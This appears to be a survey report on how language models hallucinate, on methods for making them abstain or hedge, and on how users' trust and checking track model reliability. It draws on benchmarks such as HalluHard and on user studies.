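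Applying the threshold in software worked better than training the model on four thresholds. On a scale where always abstaining scores 0, the software method scored 0.079 at a 60% threshold and 0.036 at 75%. The trained model scored 0.048 and −0.001.

Moon trained the four-threshold version only once, and the failure may be partly specific to OLMo 3. Two-threshold training raised Qwen2.5-7B's score at 75%, a threshold not used in training, from −0.054 to 0.088. Moon also cites a 2025 study by Mohamadi and colleagues in which models trained for one fixed penalty beat an external threshold when the penalty was high. Training may therefore suit an operator who knows the penalty for an error in advance and does not expect it to change.

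### What newer models add

People who cannot train a model can still benefit from its developer's training by switching to a newer release. AA-Omniscience gives a rough idea of how much this can help. As before, its hallucination rates are calculated only over the questions that a model did not get fully right.

When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the benchmark in November 2025, even the best models gave only slightly more right answers than wrong ones. In its later results, GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy, at 57%, and Grok 4.20 had the lowest hallucination rate, at 17%. On the revised question set of October 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, at 79%, and Gemini 4 Carbon has the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%.

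Scores from before and after the revision are not directly comparable because Artificial Analysis (2026) removed questions that had become too easy or were already public, added new ones and corrected ambiguous ones. Removing easy questions should have lowered scores, so the improvement is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

These figures also do not isolate the effect of training a model to abstain, or of any other single change, because generations can differ in size, training text, post-training and how long they reason before answering. Artificial Analysis suggested that Grok 4 led on accuracy at the launch because of its size, which Elon Musk had put at 3 trillion parameters. Anthropic's models led on net score because they had low hallucination rates.

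One comparison comes closer to showing the effect of an inference-time setting. GPT-5.5 got 57% of the questions right at its highest reasoning setting and 56% at the next one down. The extra reasoning added about one point, far less than the difference between model generations.

### Cost, delay and access to the weights

The methods also differ in what they demand from an operator.

| Method | Access needed | Cost before use | Added cost per question | Control over coverage |
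|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt to abstain | Ordinary use | Almost none | Almost none | Weak, and depends on wording |
| Two-answer check | Ordinary use | None | A second answer and a comparison | One fixed level |
| Semantic entropy filter | Ordinary use | Labelled answers to set the threshold | About ten answers, and comparisons of their meaning | Adjustable |
| Probe filter | Internal signals | Labelled answers to fit the probe | Very little | Adjustable |
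| Abstention training | Weights | Training hardware and labelled questions | None | About one level per training run |
| TAPS with a probe | Weights and internal signals | Training, then fitting the probe | Very little | Adjustable |

The training is not especially demanding for a small model. Zhang and colleagues trained on at most 10,000 questions per dataset, using one machine with eight A100 graphics processors, four of which ran the model that judged the answers. A frontier model would need far more hardware. A hospital or law firm that rents a frontier model also usually can't access its weights or internal signals, so it can realistically only change its prompts, ask for repeated answers, use search or switch models.

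The number of questions a service handles also affects the choice. Semantic entropy needs no training, but a service that handles a million questions has to generate about ten million extra answers. Software can generate them in parallel to save time, though the user still has to wait while it compares them. A probe avoids most of this extra computation and delay, so it suits a busy service that runs an open model.

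Altinisik, Fatehkia and colleagues (2026), in *Do I Really Know?*, also see the delay and complexity of separate checks as a weakness. Their method, VeriFY, trains the model to check its own answers. The model drafts an answer, writes and answers a checking question, answers the original question again, and abstains if its two answers conflict. Training does not reward the model for reproducing wrong drafts, so the model can learn from the check without learning the error. The trained model needs only one call, but it must still write out the check before it replies.

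The benefit of training over checking whether repeated answers agree depended on the model. On TriviaQA, Gemma-2-9B gave 74.3% right and 9.7% wrong answers after one version of this training. The figures were almost the same, 74.0% and 11.3%, when it abstained because sampled answers disagreed. For Qwen2.5-3B, the repeated-answer check withheld nearly three quarters of the right answers, while the trained version kept 90% of them. Training seems more worthwhile for a small model whose answers vary a lot even on questions it can answer correctly.

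Any change to the weights can also make an existing filter less effective. In the TAPS experiments, accuracy training made Llama-3.1-8B's own confidence signals much less useful on two of the three question sets, and a probe worked well only because the researchers refitted it to the new model. A customer who filters answers from a vendor's model faces the same problem whenever the vendor updates the model.

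## Do the gains carry over to long conversations and professional work?

Most of the gains described so far were measured on short questions with one right answer. A lawyer preparing a memo usually wants several paragraphs with sources, then asks follow-up questions. Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026), in *HALLUHARD*, note that GPT-5 with reasoning and web search gets 95.1% of SimpleQA right, which is about the highest score possible because roughly 3% of the test's own answers are probably wrong. On their harder test, a newer GPT model with web search failed on 38% of what they checked.

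### Three answers in a row, with sources

HalluHard, released in February 2026, has 950 opening questions: 250 each on legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. The tested model answers the opening question and then two follow-ups. A second language model plays the user, reading the conversation so far before writing each follow-up. Except in programming, each question comes with an instruction to cite sources for factual claims.

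A checking program then takes five claims from each answer and looks up the cited sources, reading the full text where it can, including PDFs. A claim fails if the source does not exist as cited or does not support what the model attributes to it. In one example, a model cited the SimpleQA paper correctly but described its questions as covering time-sensitive knowledge, when in fact their answers must not change over time. For programming, the checker looks for packages, imports and functions that do not exist, and a single one fails the whole answer.

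| Area | GPT-5.2 Thinking, without / with search | Claude Opus 4.5, without / with search |
|---|---|---|
| Legal cases (failed claims) | 33.5% / 35.6% | 44.8% / 33.0% |
| Research papers (failed claims) | 75.3% / 52.6% | 84.0% / 29.6% |
| Medical guidelines (failed claims) | 74.0% / 48.8% | 85.6% / 29.2% |
| Programming (failed answers) | 32.2% / 15.8% | 25.7% / 29.0% |
| Average | 53.8% / 38.2% | 60.0% / 30.2% |

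Fan and colleagues call all of these failures hallucinations, but many are unsupported claims that may still be true. The instructions for checking legal claims are especially strict. A claim fails if its citation has the wrong year or page number, or if the source supports only part of the claim. The hallucination rates therefore overstate how much of the text is false and aren't comparable to SimpleQA error rates. They are closer to the share of claims that a careful lawyer would have to fix before using the text.

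The checker is fairly accurate. It agreed with two human annotators on 97.0% of judgements about whether a reference was correct, and on 87.9% of judgements about whether the source supported the claim. That comparison covered only about 120 claims from ten answers about research papers, so the checker's accuracy on law and medicine is less certain.

Search halved the average failure rate for Claude Opus 4.5 but made no real difference to GPT-5.2's legal answers or to Claude's code. On research papers, search cut the share of claims with a faulty reference from 28.1% to 6.4% for GPT-5.2 and from 38.6% to 7.0% for Claude. The share of claims that their source did not support fell from 83.9% to 29.5% for Claude, but only from 73.8% to 51.6% for GPT-5.2.

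Part of the difference may come from the sources the two models cited. GPT-5.2 found more research papers, which are often PDFs that the models could not open from a search result, while Claude cited more encyclopaedias. So Claude's lower rate may not be an advantage for a researcher who needs the papers.

Invented citations have already done harm in law. In 2023, a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had made up. We can't estimate an error rate from such incidents, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers prepare with AI or how many invented citations go unnoticed.

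### How an early error spreads

In the legal, research and medical conversations, failure rates rose from one answer to the next. The model's input for the second answer includes the first, along with any wrong references in it. Fan and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 without reasoning later repeated 34 of the 166 incorrect references in its first answers about research papers (20%), while Claude Opus 4.5 repeated 10 of 256 (4%).

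These counts fit the explanation but don't prove it. A model whose weights make a wrong reference likely might produce it again even if the earlier answer were deleted, and follow-up questions may be harder than opening ones. Most of the incorrect references were not repeated, so repetition can explain only part of the rise. A better test is to ask the same question with and without the earlier error in the conversation, as Pagadala and colleagues did with search agents. In that test, Gemma 4 31B often repeated its earlier error when the passages it was reading lacked the answer, but rarely when they contained it.

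In programming conversations, by contrast, later answers had fewer failures. These conversations tended to start with a broad request to build something and then narrow to fixing one function, which left the model less room to make things up. Failures therefore depend on whether users later ask for more or less detail, as well as on the length of the conversation.

Models also abstain less often in long answers. In a side experiment, Fan and colleagues asked 350 short questions, some about obscure real artworks and papers and some about invented ones. The models abstained much more often than they did in long answers. They also declined questions about invented items more often than questions about obscure real ones, perhaps because the training text contains some trace of the real items, which prompts a guess. A company that tests abstention with made-up names will therefore probably overestimate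 how often a model abstains on obscure real items.

More reasoning helped only some models. On legal cases, GPT-5.2 failed on 46.4% of claims without reasoning, and on 28.8%, 33.5% and 25.7% at low, medium and high reasoning effort. Claude Opus 4.5's failure rate stayed between 44.7% and 46.2% at all three effort levels. With more effort, both models cited more sources, which gave them more chances to get something wrong.

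Newer models did better. GPT-5.2 without reasoning or search averaged 58.8%, down from 71.8% for GPT-5, released four months earlier. The most recent models in the study date from December 2025, and today's are probably better still. Models have improved a lot on AA-Omniscience since then, but it tests specialist questions asked one at a time. Concluding from it that long, sourced answers have improved as much would assume that the gains carry over.

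### Warnings and missing options in medical questions

In *When Confidence Fails*, Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026) tested whether warning a model that information may be incomplete makes it more careful. They used 500 multiple-choice questions from Indian medical entrance exams and asked the model each question four times, first with no warning and then with three increasingly strong ones. The mildest warning mentioned that some clinical details might be incomplete. The strongest told the model that the information might not be enough for a definite diagnosis and that it should answer cautiously if unsure.

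The warnings changed little. Between no warning and the strongest one, GPT-5's accuracy went from 82.8% to 83.6% and its average stated confidence from 80.9% to 79.8%. For GPT-4o, accuracy went from 78.4% to 80.4% and confidence from 90.9% to 89.5%. Tahermazandarani and colleagues take this as a failure to respond to uncertainty, which seems too harsh. The questions kept all their clinical details whatever the warning said, and the models answered them about as accurately as before, so there was little reason for confidence to fall.

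This reading omits a small benefit. The share of questions that GPT-4o got wrong with high confidence fell from 18.0% to 13.0%, and the share for the smaller GPT-4o mini fell from 24.8% to 16.2%. GPT-4o mini's accuracy also dropped slightly, from 70.6% to 68.2%.

In a second experiment, the researchers replaced the correct option with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer", so every other option was wrong.

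| Model | Chose "insufficient information" | Wrong answers with more than 80% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38.2% | 42.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 36.8% | 42.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 23.8% | 76.0% |
| GPT-5 | 19.2% | 18.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 15.6% | 82.8% |

Both columns are shares of all 500 questions. The best model abstained on only 38% of them, and the newest, GPT-5, did so half as often. However, GPT-5 reported lower confidence in its wrong answers. A filter that withheld every answer at or below 80% confidence would have stopped about 77% of GPT-5's wrong answers but only about 31% of GPT-4o's. It would also withhold some right answers in ordinary use, and the study does not give enough detail to work out how many.

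Replacing the right answer with "insufficient information" does not remove any information about the patient. A model that knew the answer would have enough information but no correct option to choose, so "insufficient information" would also be untrue. "None of the above" would have been a fairer choice, and the models might have abstained more often. The experiment is good evidence that these models tend to pick from a list even when everything on it is wrong. It is weaker evidence of how they would handle a doctor's incomplete notes, where information about the patient is missing.

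### Asking for advice instead of analysis

A model can also show good judgement in one setting but not in another. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (Okumura, June 2026) tested two Claude models, one GPT model and one Gemini model on six scenarios about companies that had adopted AI. Each scenario reported a correlation that did not establish a cause. In one, firms that used AI agents held fewer meetings, but they might have adopted the agents because they already wanted fewer meetings.

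Okumura presented each scenario in two ways. The academic version asked the model to examine the data logically in terms of cause and effect. The practical version gave the same data and asked for advice on a management decision, in a form that the user could present at a meeting. A response counted as cautious only if it named at least one specific alternative explanation, such as reverse causation or some other change at the firm, and not if it just made a general remark about being careful.

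| Model | Cautious, academic prompt | Cautious, practical prompt | Cautious after a request to reconsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 16.7% | 93.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 100% | 18.3% | 98.3% |
| GPT 5.5 | 100% | 16.7% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91.7% | 6.7% | 73.3% |

The last column comes from a second run, in which Okumura followed each practical answer with the prompt "Please reconsider this judgment from the perspective of causal relationships." Before this prompt, 6.7% to 18.3% of the answers were cautious, similar to the first run.

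Nearly all the caution under the practical prompt came from one scenario, in which the user asked how the company should judge the matter and 34 of 40 responses were cautious. In the other five scenarios, the user wanted help with a proposal or an explanation for a meeting, and only 1 of 200 responses was cautious. Okumura noticed this split afterwards and had only one scenario of the first kind, so it needs a proper test. It suggests that users could easily try asking how to assess the evidence before asking what to do about it.

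Okumura concludes that the models are capable of caution but that pressure to be helpful suppresses it. The results clearly support the capability, but are less clear about the effect of pressure, because the academic prompt and the request to reconsider both mentioned causal relationships and the practical prompt did not. The models may have discussed causes only when the prompt mentioned them. A practical prompt that also asked about causes would help separate the two explanations.

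The evidence was also weak in every scenario, so the best response was always to hold back. A model that raised doubts about everything would have got a perfect score. As with instructions to say "I don't know", a fair test needs both kinds of case, so it should include some scenarios in which the evidence supports acting. Okumura's prompts were all in Japanese, and Claude Opus 4.7 graded the responses, including its own. Okumura graded 50 of the responses blind and agreed with the model on 90% of them.

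Still, self-correction worked much better here than on factual questions. The models already had the information they needed, since rereading the scenario is enough to think of alternative explanations.

### A list of known errors as instructions

Someone who uses a model for one kind of work can study its mistakes and write a prompt meant to prevent them. Rahmanian, Khomh and colleagues (2026) did this for a software design task in *Tracing Hallucinations in LLM Reasoning for UML Class Diagram Generation*. A UML class diagram shows the kinds of things a program will handle, such as customers and orders, and how they relate. The model reads a written description of what the program should do and produces code for the diagram.

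The researchers read 60 chains of reasoning from DeepSeek-R1 and sorted its errors into eleven types in three groups. Errors in the first group depart from the written requirements, for example by adding a relationship nobody asked for. The second group covers flaws in the reasoning, such as repeatedly reversing a decision about a class for no reason in the text. In the third group, the final code does not match the reasoning that led to it.

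They turned the first two groups into instructions. The model had to justify each class with a quotation from the requirements, give quantities only where the text supported them, and reread the requirements before finishing. The third group became a separate review after the diagram was done. They tried this on 13 descriptions with three models and scored the diagrams by F1. This score combines the share of a diagram's elements that are correct with the share of required elements it contains, so a model cannot raise it much by leaving things out.

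| Model | Plain prompt | With instructions | With instructions and review |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Qwen3-8B | 78.8 | 84.0 | 83.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 85.5 | 89.9 | 88.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 83.6 | 86.1 | 86.9 |

The instructions raised every model's F1, by 4.0 points on average. The review then lowered F1 for two models and raised it for one. The review compared the diagram with the model's reasoning, so it could make the two agree without correcting a mistake in the reasoning.

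It is harder to tell how much of the gain came from the list of errors. The plain prompt only told the model that it was a helpful assistant that creates UML diagrams. As with Self-Refine, a weak first prompt may have made the method look more effective than it is. A general instruction to work carefully and reread the text might have produced some of the same improvement, but Rahmanian and colleagues did not test one.

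A list of errors can also go out of date. When the researchers examined 20 chains of reasoning from the newer DeepSeek-V4-Pro, mismatches between reasoning and code made up 5.8% of its errors, compared with 48.2% for DeepSeek-R1. The share of errors that were departures from the requirements rose from 30.9% to 56.7%. The sample is small, but the difference is large. A review step built around DeepSeek-R1's most common kind of error would target few of the newer model's errors.

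### The same question on another day

Chatbots' answers change even without a known upgrade. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks in 2026. Its *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* covers 22 of those questions, from simple facts to disputed subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. Many of the answers were accurate, but chatbots sometimes presented old figures or policies as current, or gave the rules for one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere. In a few cases a chatbot's answers were clearly inconsistent, and one model stopped giving a coherent answer altogether.

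Such changes could have several causes, including randomness in picking tokens, different search results and an unannounced update to the model. Randomness alone can make a single test misleading. A chatbot with a 95% chance of answering a question correctly on any given day will probably pass a one-off test. But if it is asked once a day for 70 days and its answers are independent, it has a 97% chance of getting the question wrong at least once.

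The results also depend heavily on which questions the testers choose. None of the models in the ten-week test repeated the central falsehoods about its more sensitive topics. But when Full Fact (2026) asked chatbots in August about fake content and false claims circulating online at the time, several repeated misinformation. This happened both before and after the charity published its own articles about the claims, which can help only if a model finds and uses them.

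Accuracy also depends on how a question is asked. In February 2026, researchers put 2,100 questions about the day's news to six chatbots, in six regions and languages. According to Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI*, many of the chatbots got more than 90% of the multiple-choice questions right, but they did worse in Hindi, and accuracy fell sharply when a question contained a slightly false premise. Users often get a detail wrong when they ask a question, so a test made only of questions with true premises will overstate how well a chatbot serves them.

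Giving models examples to follow, a standard prompting technique, may make their answers worse. The Open Data Institute (ODI) tested models on questions about British public services and found that with examples, their answers were shorter, less accurate, and included more material that the government's website did not support.

### What a deployer has to retest

How much search helps depends on the task, how cautious an answer is depends on what the user asks for, and how useful an error list is depends on the model version. A law firm that has tuned its prompts and search on research questions therefore can't assume they work on case law. It needs test questions from each kind of work, in the words its staff use, including requests for a recommendation and questions with a mistaken detail. Some tests should run for several turns, since checking only the first answer would miss errors that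 build up later. After a model update, the firm would have to repeat the tests, check again which errors are common, and refit any confidence filter.

Small improvements take a lot of checking to confirm. If the firm wants to know whether a new prompt has cut unsupported claims from 30% to 25%, it needs to check about 1,250 claims from each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. It needs more if many of the claims come from the same answers. Fan and colleagues report that their annotators took around ten hours to extract and check just over 120 claims. At that pace, 2,500 claims would take about 200 hours. An automatic checker takes far less time, but theirs disagreed with people 12% of the time about whether a source supported a claim, so the firm would still have to check a sample by hand for each new kind of work.

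## Does people's trust follow a model's reliability?

A law firm may spend weeks confirming that a new prompt has lowered its AI system's error rate, but the lawyers who use the system mostly see only its answers. How much they rely on it depends on how those answers read and on what they already think of chatbots, and both can stay the same when the error rate changes.

### Ratings, acceptance and checking

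The simplest measure of trust is a rating. Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026), in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, surveyed 1,503 US adults in May 2025. Only 11% called the results of generative AI very trustworthy, and 70% said that it makes mistakes at least sometimes. High trust was linked more strongly to finding the technology useful than to being familiar with it. People who found it very or extremely useful had 21 times the odds of high trust of people who saw no use in it. People who were very familiar with it had only 2.3 times the odds of people who did not know it. Some people may find AI useful because it has given them right answers, but we can't tell that from a rating.

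Another measure is acceptance, or how often a person's final answer matches the model's. Over-reliance means accepting a wrong answer, and under-reliance means rejecting a right one. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 questions right, and a user accepts 80 of its answers, picked at random. The user's acceptance rate matches the model's accuracy, but on average the user accepts 16 of the 20 wrong answers and rejects 16 of the 80 right ones. Trust that is correct on average can therefore be useless for deciding whether to accept a particular answer, just as a model's confidence can be calibrated without being higher for right answers than for wrong ones.

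Researchers can also measure how often people check AI output, but surveys seem to disagree. About 75% of the people who answered Kelley and colleagues' question about checking said they do it at least some of the time. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) cites one survey in which fewer than one in three users verify AI content, and another in which 66% of employees rely on it without checking. The wording may explain much of the difference, since someone who looks up one answer in ten checks "at least some of the time" but also relies on most answers unchecked. All of these figures are self-reported, and people may overstate how often they check because it sounds responsible.

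Attitude and behaviour can differ because checking takes effort. A doctor who trusts a chatbot may still look up a dose because a mistake could kill someone, while a student who distrusts it may hand in its answer because the essay is due in an hour. Behaviour may also shape attitude. In an experiment in *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), some participants saw an AI-written explanation that recommended whether to accept an answer, while others saw a source document. The first group trusted the explanation no more than the second trusted the document, but they missed more errors and came to trust the system behind the answers more. One interpretation in the paper is that they accepted more answers and so concluded that the system must be accurate.

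### Estimating accuracy from a model's prose

A model's internal signals carry some information about which of its answers are right. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda et al., 2024) tested how much of that information reaches the reader. The models it used are now old, but the experiment is still the clearest measurement of the problem.

The researchers used multiple-choice questions for GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2, and trivia questions for GPT-4o. They measured each model's confidence from its token probabilities on the multiple-choice questions and from P(True) on the trivia questions. Then 301 people each read the model's explanations for 40 questions and estimated the probability that each answer was right, without seeing the model's own confidence.

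In the first experiment, participants read explanations in the model's ordinary style. The table compares the AUROC of the model's internal confidence with that of people's estimates.

| Model and questions | Model's internal confidence | People's estimates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o, trivia | 0.78 | 0.59 |

Since 0.5 is chance, readers beat guessing by only about a third as much as the models' own signals did. They also overestimated the models' accuracy. Knowing the subject did not seem to help. In the GPT-3.5 experiments, the average gap between people's estimates and the true accuracy was about 29 percentage points, whether or not they rated themselves as knowledgeable about the topic.

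People probably overestimate a model's accuracy less in ordinary use. Steyvers and colleagues chose questions to cover low and high model confidence about equally, which made the set unusually hard. GPT-3.5 got 55% right and PaLM 2 got 50%. A participant who expected the model to do as well as it usually did would therefore have overestimated its accuracy. The hard questions don't explain as easily why participants were poor at telling right answers from wrong ones, because that depends on how they ranked answers within the same set.

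In a second experiment, the researchers varied the length of the explanations and how sure they sounded. For GPT-3.5, long explanations were about 115 words and short ones 34, while the shortest replies gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am not sure". People were more confident in an answer when the explanation was longer, but they were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none. Readers who take detail as a sign of knowledge will therefore trust a model too much when its explanations are long.

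Participants' confidence in the model's answers was lowest when it said it was not sure, higher for "somewhat sure" and highest for "sure". Participants had seen these phrases regardless of how confident the model was, so the researchers then kept only the estimates where the phrase happened to match the model's internal confidence. In this subset, participants' estimates were closer to the model's true accuracy than with ordinary explanations, and better separated right answers from wrong ones.

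This was a simulation, since no participant used a system whose wording consistently matched its confidence. People might rely on the wording more once they learned that it reflected the system's confidence. The result also depends on readers interpreting a phrase the same way, but *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (Yeh, Dong and colleagues, 2026) points out that different readers attach different probabilities to the same words.

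Matching the wording to the model's confidence improved participants' estimates but not the accuracy of their own answers to the multiple-choice questions, because people who recognise a doubtful answer may still not know the correct one. A warning is more useful to someone who can look the answer up. Participants chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose another, they were right 33% of the time, while the model's answer would have been right 39% of the time. A high acceptance rate need not indicate high trust, since someone who gives an answer a 40% chance of being right should still choose it if they know of nothing better.

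### Prior trust and a friendly tone

In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) recorded whether people looked things up when given the chance. They asked 199 participants six multiple-choice questions, each shown with a chatbot's answer. Three of the chatbot's answers were wrong. For instance, when asked which single man-eating animal has killed the most people, the chatbot answered either a tigress from Champawat, which is correct, or the *Anopheles* mosquito. Participants could click a button to open a web search or use any other site, and a browser extension logged the pages they visited.

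Both over-reliance and under-reliance persisted. Some participants always checked the chatbot's answers, and others never did. The decision to check depended mainly on what people thought of chatbots, including how much they trusted them, and less on the particular answer. However, the researchers measured trust after the task, so participants who had just caught an error may have reported less trust. They also describe constant checking as under-reliance, but checking every answer was a good policy when half of them were wrong, and someone who checked a right answer and then accepted it lost only time.

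Consulting a second AI source predicted higher accuracy, but visiting ordinary websites did not. This may not be true of other questions, because Yazan and colleagues looked for questions on which search results conflict and took the wrong answer options from misleading results. People who searched were therefore unusually likely to find support for a wrong answer.

The experiment also tested tone by giving half of the participants a chatbot that added emojis and openings such as "Amazing question!" to the same answers. They agreed with its wrong answers more often than participants with the neutral chatbot. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes a similar result from a study by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar. The more conversational a chatbot was, the more people trusted it, even when its information was "ridiculously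 wrong". A developer can change a chatbot's tone without changing its accuracy, so trust can rise while reliability stays the same.

Trust can also rise while people's own accuracy falls. *A téves AI-tanácsoktól háromszor pontatlanabbak lettek az emberek*, a Hungarian article from PCWPlus, covers five experiments from 2026 by Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, with 3,132 participants in total. Participants answered questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's shirts in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and the AI's advice was always wrong. People with this advice answered correctly a third as often as people without it and were more than twice as confident. Ignorance could explain why they accepted the advice, as it could in Steyvers and colleagues' study, but it does not explain why they became so confident. Because the advice was always wrong, the experiments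 show how far confidence can depart from accuracy but do not measure the usual gap.

### Questioning an answer in real conversations

Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, studied 98,007 real conversations rather than running an experiment, where participants know they are being studied and the answers rarely matter to them. Some conversations came from ShareChat, a collection that users of ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Perplexity had shared publicly, and the rest came from WildChat, whose ChatGPT users had agreed to the recording. A language model classified what each user wrote after an answer, counting "What is your source?" as checking, "The notice says Monday" as challenging, and carrying on as accepting.

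Users checked or challenged the answer in 28.7% of 368,644 replies to answers that contained something checkable. Among conversations with at least five such replies, users in the most sceptical tenth questioned more than 70% of the answers. That tenth included 14.0% of the conversations that began with a request for technical help, 12.4% of those seeking information and 5.2% of those about writing. Users can often run code and see it fail, so some of the questioning in technical conversations may follow an error they have already noticed.

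The wording of an answer was a poor predictor of whether the user would question it. Accepting the answer was always the most common reaction, but the ratio of checking to accepting was 10% higher when the answer expressed uncertainty and 23% higher when the assistant suggested verifying something. When the assistant refused a request, that ratio was 83% higher, and the ratio of challenging to accepting was about twice as high. But users who dispute a refusal usually want an answer and may not doubt any fact. Together, such features of the answer predicted the user's reaction with an AUROC of 0.55, compared with 0.59 for the topic, the type of request and the position in the conversation.

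Biswas and Lin do not claim that these associations are causal. A hard question can make the answer uncertain and the user wary. Still, the pattern resembles the one in Yazan and colleagues' experiment, where checking depended more on the person than on the answer.

Answers seldom made checking easy. About 32% referred to research, reports or experts, though the program that detected these references was right only about two thirds of the time. Only 1.3% contained a written web address. The exported records do not preserve everything, so they may be missing some links that users saw on the screen.

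Conversation logs also leave out much of what a study of trust needs:

- They do not show visits to other websites. A user who looked up the answer and found it correct appears to have accepted it without question.
- The study excluded answers that received no reply, so it missed people who stopped because they were satisfied and people who gave up.
- Nobody established which answers were right. The 28.7% could consist mostly of justified doubts or mostly of wasted ones, so it measures neither over-reliance nor under-reliance.

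The classification is another source of error. One person reviewed 200 replies labelled as checking and 200 labelled as challenging, and agreed with 89% and 92% of the labels, respectively. No one measured how many sceptical replies the model had missed. Many of the checks asked the same assistant again ("Are you sure?"), and earlier experiments showed that this can make a model abandon a right answer as easily as correct a wrong one.

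### Fewer errors, less checking

If people check a model's answers less often as they come to trust it, harm falls by a smaller proportion than the error rate. In an invented example, a system is wrong on 10% of questions, and its users check 60% of its answers, catching every error in those they check. They miss the errors in the other 40%, so 4% of all answers are wrong and go unnoticed. A new version is wrong on only 4% of questions, but users check only 20% of its answers. Unnoticed errors fall to 3.2% of answers, a 20% drop, even though the system makes 60% fewer errors. If users stopped checking altogether, unnoticed errors would return to 4%.

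More generally, the share of unnoticed errors is

e × (1 − c × d)

where e is the error rate, c is the share of answers that people check, and d is the share of errors that a check catches. A smaller improvement could have left users worse off. If errors had fallen only to 6% while checking fell to 20%, unnoticed errors would have risen from 4% to 4.8%.

The example assumes that checks catch every error they cover. If they catch only half, unnoticed errors fall from 7% to 3.6%, which is close to the improvement in the system itself. When people are worse at checking, they lose less by giving it up, and the model's own accuracy matters more.

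The number of errors people catch also depends on which answers they check, and the formula assumes that they choose at random. In the example from the start of the report, model A's two levels of confidence let a user find 35 of its 40 errors by checking 50 answers, while 50 random checks would find about 20. An improvement could also make the remaining errors harder to notice. A filter that removes unstable guesses leaves the errors a model repeats with confidence, and readers may miss more of those, which would lower d. People may also ask a better system more questions. If 3.2% of answers contain an unnoticed error, 150 answers contain 4.8 of them, more than the 4 in 100 answers from the old version.

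### Do people check less as systems improve?

The evidence that checking falls in this way is indirect. In Yazan and colleagues' study, trust influenced who checked, and people who used chatbots more often trusted them more (a correlation of 0.33). If better models raise trust, checking should fall. But the correlation could also arise because people who trust chatbots choose to use them more. Yazan and colleagues also cite a 2024 study by Kim and colleagues, in which people who had AI help with medical questions checked facts less and did worse than people without it. That study did not test whether people check less when the AI system is better.

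A direct test would follow the same users before and after an upgrade and record how often they checked the model's answers and which errors they missed. None of these studies did this. Kelley and colleagues' survey covers one week in May 2025. The conversations in Biswas and Lin's study run from 2023 to 2025, when models improved quickly, but the 28.7% is an average over the whole period. The fall from 60% to 20% in the example is therefore only an illustration.

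Less checking may also be sensible. In a 2025 study by Kaiser and colleagues, also cited by Yazan and colleagues, people who used ChatGPT to search for the best of several options visited fewer websites than people who used Google, and did not choose worse. If a system's error rate falls from 10% to 4%, the average number of answers a person has to check to find one error rises from 10 to 25. If catching an error is worth the effort of 15 checks, checking is worthwhile before the improvement but not after it.

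The table applies this to 100 answers in the invented example, assuming perfect checks. The total is the number of checks plus the harm from unnoticed errors, expressed as an equivalent number of checks.

| System and habit | Unnoticed errors | Total cost if an error costs 15 checks | Total cost if an error costs 500 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old system, 60% checked | 4.0 | 120 | 2,060 |
| New system, 20% checked | 3.2 | 68 | 1,620 |
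| New system, nothing checked | 4.0 | 60 | 2,000 |
| New system, everything checked | 0 | 100 | 100 |

For the less harmful error, the user does best by not checking at all. This leaves as many unnoticed errors as the old system did but halves the user's total loss from checking and errors, an improvement that a count of unnoticed errors would miss. For the more harmful error, the user should keep checking everything, and the habit of checking one answer in five is a serious mistake.

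The case for checking less holds when people know roughly how often the system is wrong and bear the consequences of its mistakes themselves. Participants in Steyvers and colleagues' study did not know how often the system was wrong. A lawyer or doctor who skips a check saves their own time, but much of the harm from a missed error falls on the client or patient.

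## What should a system tell its users so that they know when to rely on it?

Few people can check every answer, so a system should show them which ones are most likely to be wrong. People rely on a system appropriately when they accept its right answers more often than its wrong ones, which takes more than a general rise or fall in trust.

Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 questions right. The table shows what users might do with its answers under three designs. The acceptance gap is the share of right answers users accept minus the share of wrong answers they accept.

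| What users see | Right answers accepted / rejected | Wrong answers accepted / rejected | Acceptance gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No warning | 72 / 8 | 18 / 2 | 0 points |
| The same warning on every answer | 48 / 32 | 12 / 8 | 0 points |
| A warning mainly on wrong answers | 72 / 8 | 6 / 14 | 60 points |

The blanket warning cuts the share of answers that users accept from 90% to 60%. For every 100 answers, they accept 6 fewer wrong ones but also 24 fewer right ones, so 80% of the answers they accept are still right. This is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does more than four times as much harm as a right one does good. But if errors are that harmful, users would do better to accept no answer without checking it.

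### Where the hedges fall

Hedges change what people accept. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But…*, asked 404 people medical questions, some of whom had access to answers from a fictional search engine built on a language model. When an answer began with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but", participants had less confidence in the system and agreed with it less often. Impersonal statements that there was some uncertainty had a weaker effect. Participants who saw the first-person hedges also answered more accurately, apparently because they accepted fewer wrong answers.

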